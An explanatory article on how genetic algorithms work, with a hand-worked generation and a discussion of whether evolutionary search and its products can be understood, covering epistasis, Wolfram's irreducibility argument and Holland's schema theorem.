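# Genetic algorithms and how far their search can be understood

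## How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a method of computer search that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, copies the better ones while randomly changing and combining them, and then repeats the process with the copies, often for hundreds of rounds. People use it where testing a solution is much easier than working one out, for example to lay out circuits, schedule factory jobs, set the weights of a neural network, or fit the parameters of a physical theory to measurements.

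John Holland invented the method at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and described it in his 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. According to *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996), Holland originally wanted to study adaptation in nature and bring its mechanisms into computers, rather than design algorithms for particular problems. The method has since become an ordinary tool. *evortran* (Biekötter, 2025) presents a current program library for genetic algorithms and applies it to data from the Large Hadron Collider and to simulated signals from LISA, a planned gravitational-wave detector in space.

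A genetic algorithm has few rules, and a patient person can carry them out with a pencil and some dice. Yet people who run genetic algorithms often cannot explain why a run went as it did or why the resulting solution works. Much of the disagreement about whether they ever could depends on details of the procedure, so this section describes it step by step.

### The working parts

Before the search starts, a person has to decide how to write down a candidate solution. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) uses the example of a robot that must reach an exit in no more than 100 moves. Two bits encode each of the four possible moves (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a path of 100 moves takes 200 bits. That string is the path's genotype, the encoded form that the algorithm copies and alters. The route the robot takes when it follows the string is the phenotype.

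A genotype can also encode a strategy. In the same article, Mitchell describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). A round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy that remembers only the previous round needs four letters, one reply for each outcome. CDCD, for example, encodes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Axelrod's strategies remembered three rounds, so they needed 64 letters for replies, plus six to encode an imaginary history for choosing the opening move. These 70 letters allow 2^70 possible strategies, far too many to try one by one.

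Some problems don't fit a bit string well. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, gives the example of a variable with exactly 1,200 possible values. Ten bits give only 1,024 patterns, and eleven give 2,048, which leaves 848 patterns with no meaning. The designer must either give those patterns the worst possible score or treat them as duplicates of legal values, and either choice slightly biases the search from the start.

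The algorithm starts from a population of random genotypes. For bit strings, this means a coin toss for every bit. A fitness function gives each candidate a score. The robot, for example, scores higher the closer it ends up to the exit. Whitley notes that the encoding and the fitness function are the only two main parts of most genetic algorithms that depend on the problem. Scoring can be slow. Whitley calculates that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 evaluations take more than a year, and that covers about 50 generations of 200 strings.

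Next comes selection, the choice of which candidates become parents. Holland's own algorithm used fitness-proportionate selection, in which a candidate's chance of filling any one parent's place is its score divided by the total score of the population:

p_i = f_i / (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n)

Parent selection is usually pictured as a roulette wheel on which each candidate has a slice in proportion to its score. Each spin picks one parent, and the same candidate can be picked several times. Early in a run, a few candidates may score far above the rest, and their descendants fill the population before the search has explored many possibilities. This failure is called premature convergence. Later, the scores bunch together and better candidates have little advantage. For example, a candidate scoring 102 has a slice only about 1% larger than one scoring 101, although the same one-point difference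 doubles the slice when the scores are 1 and 2.

Rank selection avoids this by using only the order of the candidates. In the version that James Baker proposed in 1985, the expected number of times a candidate becomes a parent rises in equal steps from the worst to the best. Baker recommended 1.1 for the best, which puts the worst at 0.9, so better candidates are favored only very slightly. Tournament selection needs no sorting. The algorithm draws two candidates at random and makes the better one a parent. In the version Mitchell gives, it does so with a set probability, such as 0.75, and otherwise picks the weaker one. These names are not used consistently. In Biekötter's library, "rank selection" means that the program sorts the population and takes candidates from the top until it has enough parents, which is much stricter and leaves nothing to chance.

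Crossover makes children by joining parts of two parents. In one-point crossover, the algorithm cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the tails. In uniform crossover, it chooses separately for each position which parent the child copies, usually with equal probability. An 8-bit string has seven places to cut, so one-point crossover separates two neighbouring bits one time in seven and separates the first bit from the last every time. Uniform crossover with equal probabilities separates any two bits half the time, however far apart they are. The algorithm typically applies crossover to a pair with probability 0.7 and simply copies the remaining pairs.

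Mutation then flips each bit of each child with a small probability. This probability varies a good deal. Mitchell treats 0.001 as fairly typical, while the default in Biekötter's library is one over the length of the genotype, or about one mutated gene per child. Whitley points out that such rates aren't always comparable, because some programs flip the bit while others replace it with a random one, which is the same as the old bit half the time. The same rate therefore causes only half as many changes in the second kind of program. Biekötter's standard mutation is of this second kind.

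The children replace the old population, which completes one generation. The best candidate can be lost along the way, because the wheel may not select it or because crossover or mutation may change its good bits. Many programs therefore add elitism, which Kenneth De Jong introduced in 1975 and which copies one or a few of the best candidates unchanged into the next generation. The run stops after a fixed number of generations (usually 50 to 500 or more), when a candidate scores well enough, when the computing budget runs out, or when the scores stop rising. In most real problems, none of these tests can show that the final candidate is the best possible.

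### One generation by hand

Mitchell's textbook gives a small example with a population of four strings of eight bits. A string's score is the number of ones in it, so the best possible string is 11111111. This problem is too easy to need a genetic algorithm, but the example has all the parts of one. The table below shows the first population, generated by 32 coin tosses, and each string's chance of filling one parent's place under the three kinds of selection. The ranking column uses Baker's recommended setting, and in the tournament column the better of two strings always wins.

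| String | Genotype | Score | Fitness-proportionate | Linear ranking | Tournament of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.242 | 0.167 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.500 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.225 | 0 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.258 | 0.333 |

The scores add up to 12, so the average is 3. The selection method already greatly affects which strings become parents. String B fills half the parents' places on average under two of the methods and little more than a quarter under the third. String C has no chance of becoming a parent in a strict tournament.

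The example continues with fitness-proportionate selection and a crossover probability of 0.7. Laid end to end from 0 to 1, the slices of the wheel are 0 to 0.167 for A, 0.167 to 0.667 for B, 0.667 to 0.750 for C and 0.750 to 1 for D. Mitchell reports the resulting parents, cuts and flips but not the random numbers that determined them, so the random numbers here are made up to produce the same children. In each row, a number is drawn at random, and a rule fixed in advance turns it into an outcome.

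| Decision | Number drawn (chance) | Rule (fixed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, first parent | 0.41 | Between 0.167 and 0.667 is B | B |
| First pair, second parent | 0.88 | Above 0.750 is D | D |
| First pair, crossover or not | 0.35 | Cross if below 0.7 | Cross |
| First pair, cut point | 1 | A whole number from 1 to 7, all equally likely | Cut after the first bit |
| Second pair, first parent | 0.23 | Between 0.167 and 0.667 is B | B |
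| Second pair, second parent | 0.70 | Between 0.667 and 0.750 is C | C |
| Second pair, crossover or not | 0.82 | Cross if below 0.7 | Copy both parents |

The cut divides B into 1 and 1101110, and D into 0 and 0110100. Swapping the tails gives two children, E = 10110100 and F = 01101110. The algorithm copies the second pair, B and C, unchanged.

Mutation uses one random draw for each of the 32 bits, and a bit flips if its number is below the mutation rate. Mitchell's rate of 0.001 is too low for so small an example, because two flips in one generation, as the textbook shows, would happen only about once in 2,000 generations. The rate here is one over the string length, 1/8 or 0.125, which gives an average of four flips per generation and makes two unremarkable. The two bits that flip are in bold.

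| Child | Before | Numbers drawn, one per bit | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10110100 | 0.63, 0.27, 0.91, 0.48, 0.75, **0.04**, 0.58, 0.33 | 10110000 | 3 |
| F | 01101110 | 0.82, 0.19, 0.46, 0.97, 0.31, 0.70, 0.54, 0.22 | 01101110 | 5 |
| Copy of B | 11101110 | **0.09**, 0.66, 0.38, 0.85, 0.51, 0.28, 0.94, 0.17 | 01101110 | 5 |
| Copy of C | 00100000 | 0.72, 0.43, 0.15, 0.60, 0.99, 0.36, 0.78, 0.25 | 00100000 | 1 |

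The new scores add up to 14, and the average has risen from 3 to 3.5. The four chosen parents (B, D, B and C) average 4, so selection added a full point, slightly less than the 1.17 that this wheel would add on average. Crossover cannot change the average under this scoring rule, because it only swaps bits in matching positions between two children, so the pair keeps the same number of ones. Mutation happened to turn two ones into zeros, which lowered the average by half a point.

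Chance also affected which strings survived. String A scored twice as high as C, but A left no children and C left one. This was not unusual, since A had a 48 percent chance of missing all four spins. The best string, B, was selected twice but did not survive, because one copy lost its leading 1 in the crossover with D and the other lost the same 1 to a mutation. The new population therefore contains 01101110 twice, produced in two different ways. If elitism had kept B in place of the weakest child, the average would have been 4.75 and the best score would have stayed at 6.

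All four starting strings in the first table end in 0. Selection only copies strings, and crossover only moves bits between strings at the same position, so neither can produce a 1 in the last place. Only mutation can, so without it the search would never reach 11111111.

The generation used 39 random numbers: four for choosing parents, two for deciding whether to cross them, one for the cut and 32 for mutation. Scoring and replacement used none. In practice the numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that produces a long irregular sequence from a starting number called the seed. Mitchell notes that two runs with different seeds will generally differ in their details. A person picks the remaining settings, such as the population size and the two probabilities, often by trial and error, and the success of a run can depend heavily on them.

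### Other encodings, and two relatives

Many problems are not naturally expressed in bits. *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization* (Stegherr, Heider and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturing technique in which a robot builds a part from 100 to 1,000 small patches of fibre composite. Each patch has two coordinates and an angle, so a natural genotype is a list of 300 to 3,000 real numbers. One-point and uniform crossover still work on such a list, but real numbers also allow other operators. Blend crossover, for instance, draws the child's value at random from a range that extends somewhat beyond the two parents' values. If the parents have 2 and 4 at some position, the child gets a number between 1 and 5 at the usual setting. Mutation can add a small random amount to a number instead of flipping a bit.

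Cutting and joining two parents can produce an invalid child when the genotype is an ordering. Suppose a genotype lists the cities that a salesman visits, and the parents are 1-2-3-4-5 and 3-5-1-2-4. A cut after the second city produces the child 1-2-1-2-4, which visits cities 1 and 2 twice and omits 3 and 5. The programmer must either repair such children or use a crossover that only rearranges the cities. Computer programs need another form of genotype, usually a tree in which each branching point is an operation and the branches below it are its inputs. Crossover then swaps a branch of one parent for a branch of the other.

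Genetic programming is a related method that evolves such program trees. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg introduced in the 1960s to optimise devices such as airfoils, work on real numbers. Early versions made new candidates by mutation alone. These methods are not sharply separated, and Mitchell concedes that researchers in the field do not all agree on a rigorous definition of "genetic algorithm".

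### What there is to understand

Somebody who says that they don't understand a genetic algorithm could mean the algorithm, the run or the product. The algorithm is the set of rules and settings. A run is one execution of it, from the first population to the last, and the product is the solution that the run delivers. In the four-string example, understanding the algorithm means knowing how the wheel, the cut and the flips work. Understanding the run means knowing, for example, why 11101110 died out while 01101110 appeared twice. If the run had stopped there and delivered 01101110, anyone could see why that string scores 5 without knowing anything about the run. When the product is an electronic circuit or a long program, seeing why it works may be much harder.

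In practice, people do ask for these explanations separately. Stegherr and colleagues collected specialists' requirements for five physics-based problems. For a robot arm that draws with a pen, the specialists cared much more about the solution than about how the search had reached it, though they did want to know how much of the search space it had covered. Specialists in shape optimisation wanted to understand the search process and why the algorithm was configured as it was, but did not ask for explanations of the result. For the fibre patches, and for a medical imaging method that reconstructs electrical conductivity inside the body, the specialists wanted all three. Five cases from one university are not a representative sample, but they show that explaining the solution can leave questions about the search unanswered, and vice versa.

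Understanding also comes in degrees, and the literature often uses two terms for them, interpretability and explainability. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) defines interpretability as a person's ability to follow how a model reaches its decisions without outside aids. Explainability is the weaker property that people can understand the model with the help of explanations, even if its exact logic is too complex to trace. An explanation may be a picture, a few numbers or a sentence, and it need not be complete. Both definitions can easily be applied to algorithms, runs and products as well. Both properties depend on the person, since a newcomer may be unable to follow something that an expert understands unaided.

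Interpretability also depends on the size of the run. The generation above is interpretable because a reader can check all 39 draws in a few minutes. Each draw in a larger run is no harder to check, but there are far more of them. At the bottom of the ranges that Mitchell gives as typical, with 50 strings of 50 bits over 50 generations, mutation alone takes 125,000 draws. With 1,000 strings of 1,000 bits over 500 generations, it takes 500 million.

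There are three views on how much a person can still understand at that scale. One is that nobody can usefully follow an evolutionary search, however simple its rules. Another, which goes back to Holland, is that the method succeeds for a general reason, which is that crossover combines good partial solutions, or schemata, into better whole ones. The third is that people can explain a particular run afterwards from its trace, the stored record of its candidates, their scores and their parents.

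## The view that evolutionary search cannot be followed

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the program never receives an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily, and when the program is tested on ten people who appear equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones.

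Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" a program judges applicants by race if it is a complicated neural network or was produced by a genetic algorithm. They consider decision trees (charts of successive questions) and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another) much easier to inspect. An auditor inspecting one of those might discover that it uses address information about people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

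This claim is about the finished lending model that a run produces, and it has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker, "nearly impossible", leaves some room for a determined investigator. The stronger appears a little later, when the paper describes a borrower whom every bank turns down for reasons that "nobody can find out even in principle". The paper doesn't argue for either version, and its comparison of genetic algorithms with decision trees is not quite like with like, because a genetic algorithm is a way of searching and a decision tree is one of the things it can find. If the genotypes encode decision trees, an auditor can read the winning tree as easily as any other tree of its size, even if nobody can say why the search ended with that one. So the fact that a model evolved is not enough to show that it can't be understood.

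Singh, Brownlee and Cairns (2022) write in *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic* that, despite recent advances in theory, how a genetic algorithm arrives at its solution remains largely unexplained to its users. They worry that users will distrust these solutions, and that the distrust may be justified, because genetic algorithms are good at finding loopholes in how a problem is defined. For example, a schedule may score well on distance and cost but be bad for the people who work to it, because the score left out their preferences. Stegherr and colleagues add that it is often difficult to give guarantees for an evolutionary algorithm's results or estimate their uncertainty.

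### Where the difficulty comes from

Several features of an evolutionary search make the run, the product or both hard to follow, but none of them makes the algorithm itself harder to understand.

One argument for this view is that nobody has a reason for the changes. An engineer who alters a design usually expects the alteration to achieve something, and can say what. In the four-string example, a copy of B lost its leading 1 only because of a random draw. Running the program again with the same seed would reproduce the flip but would not supply a reason for it. A changed candidate survives because of its score, but there is no reason for trying that change rather than another. The random starting population can also strongly influence the rest of the search, as Stegherr and colleagues point out. All this mainly affects the run. It affects the product indirectly, because a puzzled user has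 no designer to ask what a part is for.

Another difficulty is that the score covers the whole genotype at once. *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2023) describes the usual practice when the candidates are programs, which is to run each one on several test problems and condense its measured performance into one or a few numbers. The search uses only those numbers, which leave out much of the information in the measurements. If a child differs from its parent in three genes and scores higher, one of the changes may have helped a lot while the other two did slight harm. Useless and even harmful genes can spread this way alongside good ones, which is called hitchhiking.

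Better scoring can reduce this problem. *Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* (2022) proposes a method that improves a program in small steps and scores its parts to show more precisely which are faulty. It favours programs written in a functional style, where changing one expression cannot have hidden effects on others, but many products cannot be divided into such independent parts.

Parallel lineages also make a run harder to follow, though they don't make its product harder to understand. A child of crossover has two parents and up to four grandparents, and ten generations back its family tree has up to 1,024 places. A population of 50 can fill them only if the same individuals appear many times. Different stretches of the final genotype also come from different ancestors, so there may be no single line of descent to trace.

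Indirect encodings affect both. In the robot example, a reader can work out the path directly from the bits. Other genotypes are instructions that the computer must carry out, sometimes for thousands of steps, before there is anything to score. A small change in these instructions may alter the whole result or none of it. Physical hardware can also make a design's behaviour hard to work out from the design itself, as in a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in the 1990s.

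Finally, many mutations do not change the score. A chart of the best score then shows a flat line while the genotypes keep changing, and some of these neutral changes may be necessary for a later improvement. Anyone who looks only at the generations in which the score rose will miss them. Neutral changes also leave the evolved solution with genes whose values are accidental. Singh and colleagues call this noise and would like to remove it without making the solution worse.

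### When a gene is both good and bad

Epistasis, the dependence of one gene's effect on the values of other genes, makes trouble for explanations of the run and of the product. Two genes are enough to show how. Suppose the four possible genotypes have these scores:

| Genotype | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Changing the first gene from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 2 to 1 if the second gene is 0. If the second gene is 1, the same change raises the score from 1 to 3. Now let q be the share of the population that has a 1 at the second gene, and assume that the two genes vary independently. On average, a 1 at the first gene then changes fitness by

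q × (+2) + (1 − q) × (−1) = 3q − 1

This is zero when q is one third. The gene is harmful on average when q is lower and helpful when q is higher. At q = 0.2 it lowers the score by an average of 0.4 points, and at q = 0.5 it raises it by 0.5, although the gene and the scoring rule are the same.

A small chance difference in the starting population can therefore change the direction of selection. In a population of ten, a 1 at the first gene lowers a string's score by 0.1 points on average if three strings have a 1 at the second gene, but raises it by 0.2 if four do. When coin tosses set the starting genotypes, three or fewer strings have a 1 at the second gene about 17 percent of the time. So selection may begin by removing the 1 at the first gene in one run and spreading it in another, on the same problem and with the same settings.

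The second gene depends on the first in the same way. If p is the share with a 1 at the first gene, a 1 at the second changes fitness by 3p − 1 on average. When both shares start below one third, selection drives both down, and the population settles on 00 with a score of 2, although 11 would score 3. Getting out is hard because either mutation alone lowers the score to 1, so both bits have to flip in the same copy. That happens once in 64 copies at a mutation rate of 1/8 and once in a million at 0.001. If p starts at 0.5 and q, the share with a 1 at the second gene, starts at 0.2, selection lowers p and raises q, and the outcome depends on which crosses one third first.

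Biologists call this sign epistasis, because the effect of a mutation changes sign. *Sign Epistasis and the Geometry of Interactions* (2018) defines it for two genes as 00 being fitter than 10 and 11 being fitter than 01. Both conditions hold here, since 2 > 1 and 3 > 1. The effect of the second gene changes sign too, so this is reciprocal sign epistasis. A peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve, and according to *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), a problem can have more than one peak only if it has reciprocal sign epistasis. In this example, both 00 and 11 are peaks.

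There is also a way to measure how far knowledge about a mutation carries over from one genotype to the next. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) uses the quantity

γ* = 1 − φ_ss − 2φ_rs

where φ_ss is the share of pairs of mutations in which only one of the two effects changes sign, and φ_rs is the share in which both do. If γ* is 1, a mutation that helps one genotype also helps every genotype one step away. In the two-gene example φ_rs is 1, so γ* is −1, and anybody who generalised from one case to its neighbour would be wrong every time. Real organisms are not usually that bad, but *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes sign epistasis as common, and as the kind of interaction that makes the effects of genes hardest to predict.

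Larger groups of genes can be more misleading. Singh and colleagues test their method on a problem called Trap5, which is designed to reward steps away from the best solution. It divides a string into blocks of five bits. With a top score of 5 and a second-best of 4, a block of five ones scores 5, and every other block scores 4 minus its number of ones. An extra 1 therefore lowers the score by one point unless the other four bits are already ones, when it raises the score by five. If each of the other four is a 1 with probability q, the average effect is 6q⁴ − 1, so a 1 helps only when q is above about 64 percent. A random population starts at about 50 percent, so selection at first removes the ones that make up the best solution.

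Both examples are still easy to understand. A person who knows which genes interact can write down a formula and explain why a run went to the wrong peak. Epistasis does rule out the simpler explanation that a gene spread because it was a good gene. Real problems are harder to understand because nobody has the table of scores beforehand. Fifty genes form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and the genes in any of them might interact.

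### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

Someone with patience and good records might overcome much of this, but Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, argues that one limit would remain. He bases this on a very small model of evolution, which he described in *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (Wolfram Institute, 2024).

The organisms in the model are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. The main version has three colours, and a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which gives 27 possible combinations. The outcome of one combination is fixed, so rules differ only in the outcomes of the other 26, and there are about 2.5 trillion possible rules. The rule is the genotype. The computer starts from a single red cell, applies the rule at each step and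 stacks the successive rows into a picture, which is the phenotype.

Fitness is the number of steps before the pattern dies out, and a pattern that never dies gets zero. Evolution starts from a rule under which everything dies immediately. A mutation changes one of the rule's 26 entries to one of the two other colours, so any rule has 52 possible mutations. The program repeatedly picks a mutation at random and keeps it if the lifetime stays finite and does not fall.

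This procedure works surprisingly well. Different random sequences of mutations led to patterns that lived for 51, 107, 162 and 723 steps. The patterns often had elaborate shapes and lasted in quite different ways. In 100 runs, the search sometimes stayed at one lifetime for a very long time, but it didn't seem to get stuck for good. The lifetime would then jump suddenly, often after a single mutation.

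Neutral mutations were essential. When Wolfram required every mutation to increase the lifetime, the three-colour search stopped after one improvement. Neutral mutations also account for much of the clutter. One evolved rule used only 18 of its 26 entries to make its pattern, so the other eight could have any colours, and 3^8 = 6,561 genotypes would give the same result. In a smaller set of rules, a run took 169 mutations, many of which cancelled each other out, to reach a pattern that nine well-chosen mutations would have produced.

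Wolfram then asks why the evolved patterns live as long as they do. His answer depends on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its result much faster than by carrying out every step. He thinks that most of these cellular automata are irreducible. One pattern, which he found by sampling rules rather than by evolution, alternates between regular and random-looking stretches and then dies after 10,863 steps, with no obvious clue in its earlier behaviour that it will. Selection depends only on lifetime, so a rule with a longer finite lifetime survives whether or not it has a simple mechanism, and complicated behaviour is very common even among simple programs. Evolution therefore usually produces an irreducible computation that happens to last long enough. A short explanation of its lifetime would be a shortcut from the rule to the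 result, which irreducibility rules out.

Knowing how a search reached a pattern doesn't explain why the pattern behaves as it does. Wolfram could check every rule in a set of about two billion two-colour rules instead of evolving them. About 75 million produce patterns that eventually die, and the longest-lived of these lasts 308 steps. The longest-lived patterns in the set are elaborate, so any search that finds a pattern lasting that long will find an elaborate one. In the Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, published later in 2024, he also maps the possible evolutionary paths through these rules, treating genotypes that differ only by neutral changes as one. Of 606,081 paths, 1,260 lead to the 308-step pattern. This map is more complete than the record any real genetic algorithm leaves, but it still doesn't explain why the pattern dies at step 308 rather than step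 300.

In the same essay, Wolfram tries hard to explain two long-lived rules. One produces a shape like a blade, whose two edges move at different fixed speeds. Once a blade has formed, anyone can calculate that it will narrow to a point, and that a wider one will take longer. But Wolfram could not explain why a single red cell grows into a blade under this rule. The other rule had no useful regularity. He concludes that all we can really say about why such rules have long lifetimes is "because they do". He sees no reason to expect a "narrative explanation" of what evolution produces in general, though he hopes for broad laws about the possible paths of evolution, comparable to those of fluid mechanics.

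### How much the argument establishes

Wolfram's main model is not a genetic algorithm. It has a single lineage, in which each rule replaces the one before, and no crossover. It therefore lacks several of the difficulties described above and cannot show whether crossover assembles good partial solutions. Wolfram did try crossover briefly, with populations of 4 to 50 rules, and saw no substantial difference in the results, but he judged this mostly from pictures of a few runs, which is weak evidence. The objection matters less for understanding the evolved rules themselves, because if nobody can explain why a certain rule lives for 162 steps, that remains true however many parents the rule had.

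A more serious weakness is that Wolfram doesn't prove that the evolved rules are irreducible. He writes that "presumably" most of them are, and that he "suspects" irreducibility is why evolution works so well. Such proofs are rare. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, which have two colours and depend only on nearest neighbours. They knew of only one, rule 110, that had been proved irreducible. Failing to find an explanation after a careful search is some evidence that there isn't one, but someone else might still find it.

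Israeli and Goldenfeld also showed that a system can be predictable in outline even when its details are irreducible. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some of the information in each block, and looked for a rule that correctly predicted what remained. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are ones, its behaviour follows the much simpler rule 128, which accurately describes how the larger structures decay. For rule 110 they found only a trivial prediction, which tracks a five-cell pattern that the rule never creates. Their result shows that simple, true statements about an evolved product's outline could still be possible even if the product were proved irreducible. It doesn't refute Wolfram or supply a formula for lifetimes.

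Irreducibility also doesn't show that nobody can find out "even in principle". It rules out shortcuts, but anyone can still run the rule and watch each step. In the mortgage case, an auditor can change an applicant's address, run the program again and see whether the answer changes, without needing a formula that predicts every decision. This may be slow and may not fully explain the program, but it could be enough to settle the lawsuit.

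Wolfram allows for partial explanations. He holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regions where a simpler description works. Whenever people find a mechanism, such as the blade, he thinks they have found one of these pockets. *What's Special about Life?*, published by the Wolfram Institute in November 2025, gives the pockets a much larger role. Its experiments use four colours and a variety of goals. In one, the goal was for the row after 50 steps to consist of three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow. A successful run took about 4,000 mutations. Its early patterns were complicated, but the final one was almost completely simple. Wolfram checked this by measuring how far a standard compression program could shrink the patterns, since regular ones shrink more. Averaged over many runs, the compressed size first rose and then fell as the rules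 approached the goal.

The strictness of the goal made a large difference to how easy the solutions were to understand. When Wolfram asked only for equal amounts of the four colours in the final row, many solutions were balanced at step 50 but not just before or after, and changing one starting cell usually ruined them. He then added small disturbances to the test and rejected any mutation that made a disturbed version worse. The exact solutions that survived this often looked simple. But when the goal was a lifetime of exactly 50 steps, most of the solutions still worked for no obvious reason, and he supposes that this goal was too loose to eliminate the complexity.

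Wolfram's position is milder than it was the year before. He expects rules that evolved for a simple purpose to contain patches of mechanism that people can describe, with irreducible stretches between them. He expects this only if evolution runs long enough to reach its goal. If it stops earlier, much of the needless complexity remains. Many practical runs stop earlier because they exhaust their computing budget.

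## The view that crossover assembles good partial solutions

John Holland's explanation of genetic algorithms starts from the patterns that strings share. In the four-string example, the best string, 11101110, disappeared after one generation, apparently through bad luck. But the pattern \*11\*\*\*\*\*, which fits any string with ones in the second and third places, went from one copy to two. The best string had been the only one with this pattern, and it had scored twice the average, so selection would give the pattern two copies on average. With only four strings, matching that average exactly is partly luck. In a population of thousands, hundreds of strings may share a pattern, and chance gains and losses among them largely cancel out.

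Holland called such a pattern a schema (plural schemata). In a schema, a 1 or a 0 fixes a bit and an asterisk allows either value. The strings that fit a schema are its instances. The order of a schema, o(H), is its number of fixed bits, and its defining length, d(H), is the distance between the first fixed bit and the last. Both 10\*\*\*\* and 1\*\*\*\*1 have order 2, but their defining lengths are 1 and 5.

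There are 256 strings of eight bits but 3^8 = 6,561 schemata, so counting schemata makes a run easier to follow only if a few of them account for most of what happens. Holland thought this was true of short, fit schemata, and so did David Goldberg, an engineer whose 1989 textbook helped spread the idea.

### The schema theorem

In 1975 Holland proved a lower bound on how many instances of a schema the next generation will contain on average. Mitchell derives this bound from the three steps of the algorithm.

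Let m(H, t) be the number of instances of schema H in generation t, f(H) their average score, and f̄ the average score of the whole population. Under fitness-proportionate selection, a string with score f fills f/f̄ parents' places on average. Adding this up over all the instances of H gives

m(H, t) · f(H)/f̄

places. This part is exact.

Crossover may then break the schema up, more often if its fixed bits are far apart. A string of L bits can be cut in L − 1 places, and d(H) of these lie between the schema's outermost fixed bits. If crossover happens with probability p_c, the chance of a cut between them is p_c · d(H)/(L − 1). The theorem counts every such cut as a loss, although some do no harm because the other parent has the same bits. So at least a fraction 1 − p_c · d(H)/(L − 1) of the instances survive.

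Mutation leaves any one fixed bit alone with probability 1 − p_m, and all of them with probability (1 − p_m)^o(H). Multiplying the three factors gives the schema theorem:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · f(H)/f̄ · [1 − p_c · d(H)/(L − 1)] · (1 − p_m)^o(H)

E stands for the average over all the random draws. The theorem is an inequality because the derivation overcounts losses and leaves out new instances. For example, if 1000000 and 0100000 cross after the first bit, one child is 1100000, which fits 11\*\*\*\*\* although neither parent did.

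Whitley compares two schemata on strings of 12 bits, 11\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\* and 1\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*1. Suppose that a population of 100 contains 25 instances of each, about what a random population would have, and that both score 20 percent above average. With p_c = 0.7 and p_m = 0.001, the theorem gives these lower bounds:

Short: 25 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 1/11) × 0.999² = 28.0

Long: 25 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 11/11) × 0.999² = 9.0

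Selection alone would bring each schema to 30. Mutation reduces each by only 0.2 percent, so nearly all the difference comes from crossover. The short schema must score about 7 percent above average to be sure of growing, while the long one must score more than three times the average.

### Many schemata at once

A single string is an instance of many schemata. Holland's *Scientific American* article *Genetic Algorithms* (1992) gives the example of 11011001, which fits 256 schemata, including 11\*\*\*\*\*\*, 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1 and \*\*0\*\*00\*. Scoring the string provides a little evidence about each of them. Selection then raises or lowers their numbers at the same time, although the program never calculates any schema's average score. Holland called this implicit parallelism and considered it the method's central advantage.

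Whitley shows the effect with 21 strings, looking only at their first three bits, which have 27 schemata. Four of the strings began with 1\*1 and had an average fitness of 1.7, where 1 is the population average. Selection should therefore have produced 6.8 copies, and it produced 7. It should have produced 6.1 copies of \*11, and it produced 8. Most of the other schemata also came fairly close, but this tested selection alone, before crossover had changed any strings.

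Some researchers went further and claimed that a population of N strings usefully processes about N³ schemata. They based this on a count of the schemata that have enough instances to sample. In a population of 64 random strings of 64 bits, for example, each of the 333,312 schemata with three fixed bits has about eight instances, and 333,312 is more than 64³ = 262,144. Whitley accepts the count for a wide range of practical population sizes, but objects that it shows only how many schemata can be sampled. Processing them usefully would also require some independence between them, and 64 scores cannot provide 333,312 independent measurements.

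### The building-block hypothesis

Implicit parallelism is meant to explain how a run finds good short schemata. The building-block hypothesis adds that crossover joins these into longer, fitter schemata, then joins those in turn, until it has assembled a complete good solution. Tettamanzi (2020) quotes the standard wording in a set of lecture slides: the algorithm works through the "juxtaposition of short, low-order, high-performance schemata". If the hypothesis were generally true, both runs and the solutions they produce would be much easier to explain, because a researcher could list the parts of a winning string, measure what each one contributes, and find the generations in which crossover joined them.

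The schema theorem does not imply this hypothesis, because the theorem concerns schemata already in the population and the hypothesis is about how new ones arise. Crossover enters the theorem only as a loss, so the bound is highest when the crossover rate p_c is zero. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) acknowledge in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that the theorem does not address how new schemata are discovered. They call it a "folk theorem" that genetic algorithms beat other common methods on many hard problems because crossover combines partial solutions, and they designed the Royal Road functions to test such beliefs by experiment.

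Fit parts don't always belong to the best solution, either. In Trap5, the earlier problem with misleading blocks of five bits, selection at first favours zeros, although the best blocks are all ones. The fit short schemata are therefore made of zeros. The schema theorem still holds, but even if crossover joins these schemata very efficiently, the result is 00000, the second-best solution.

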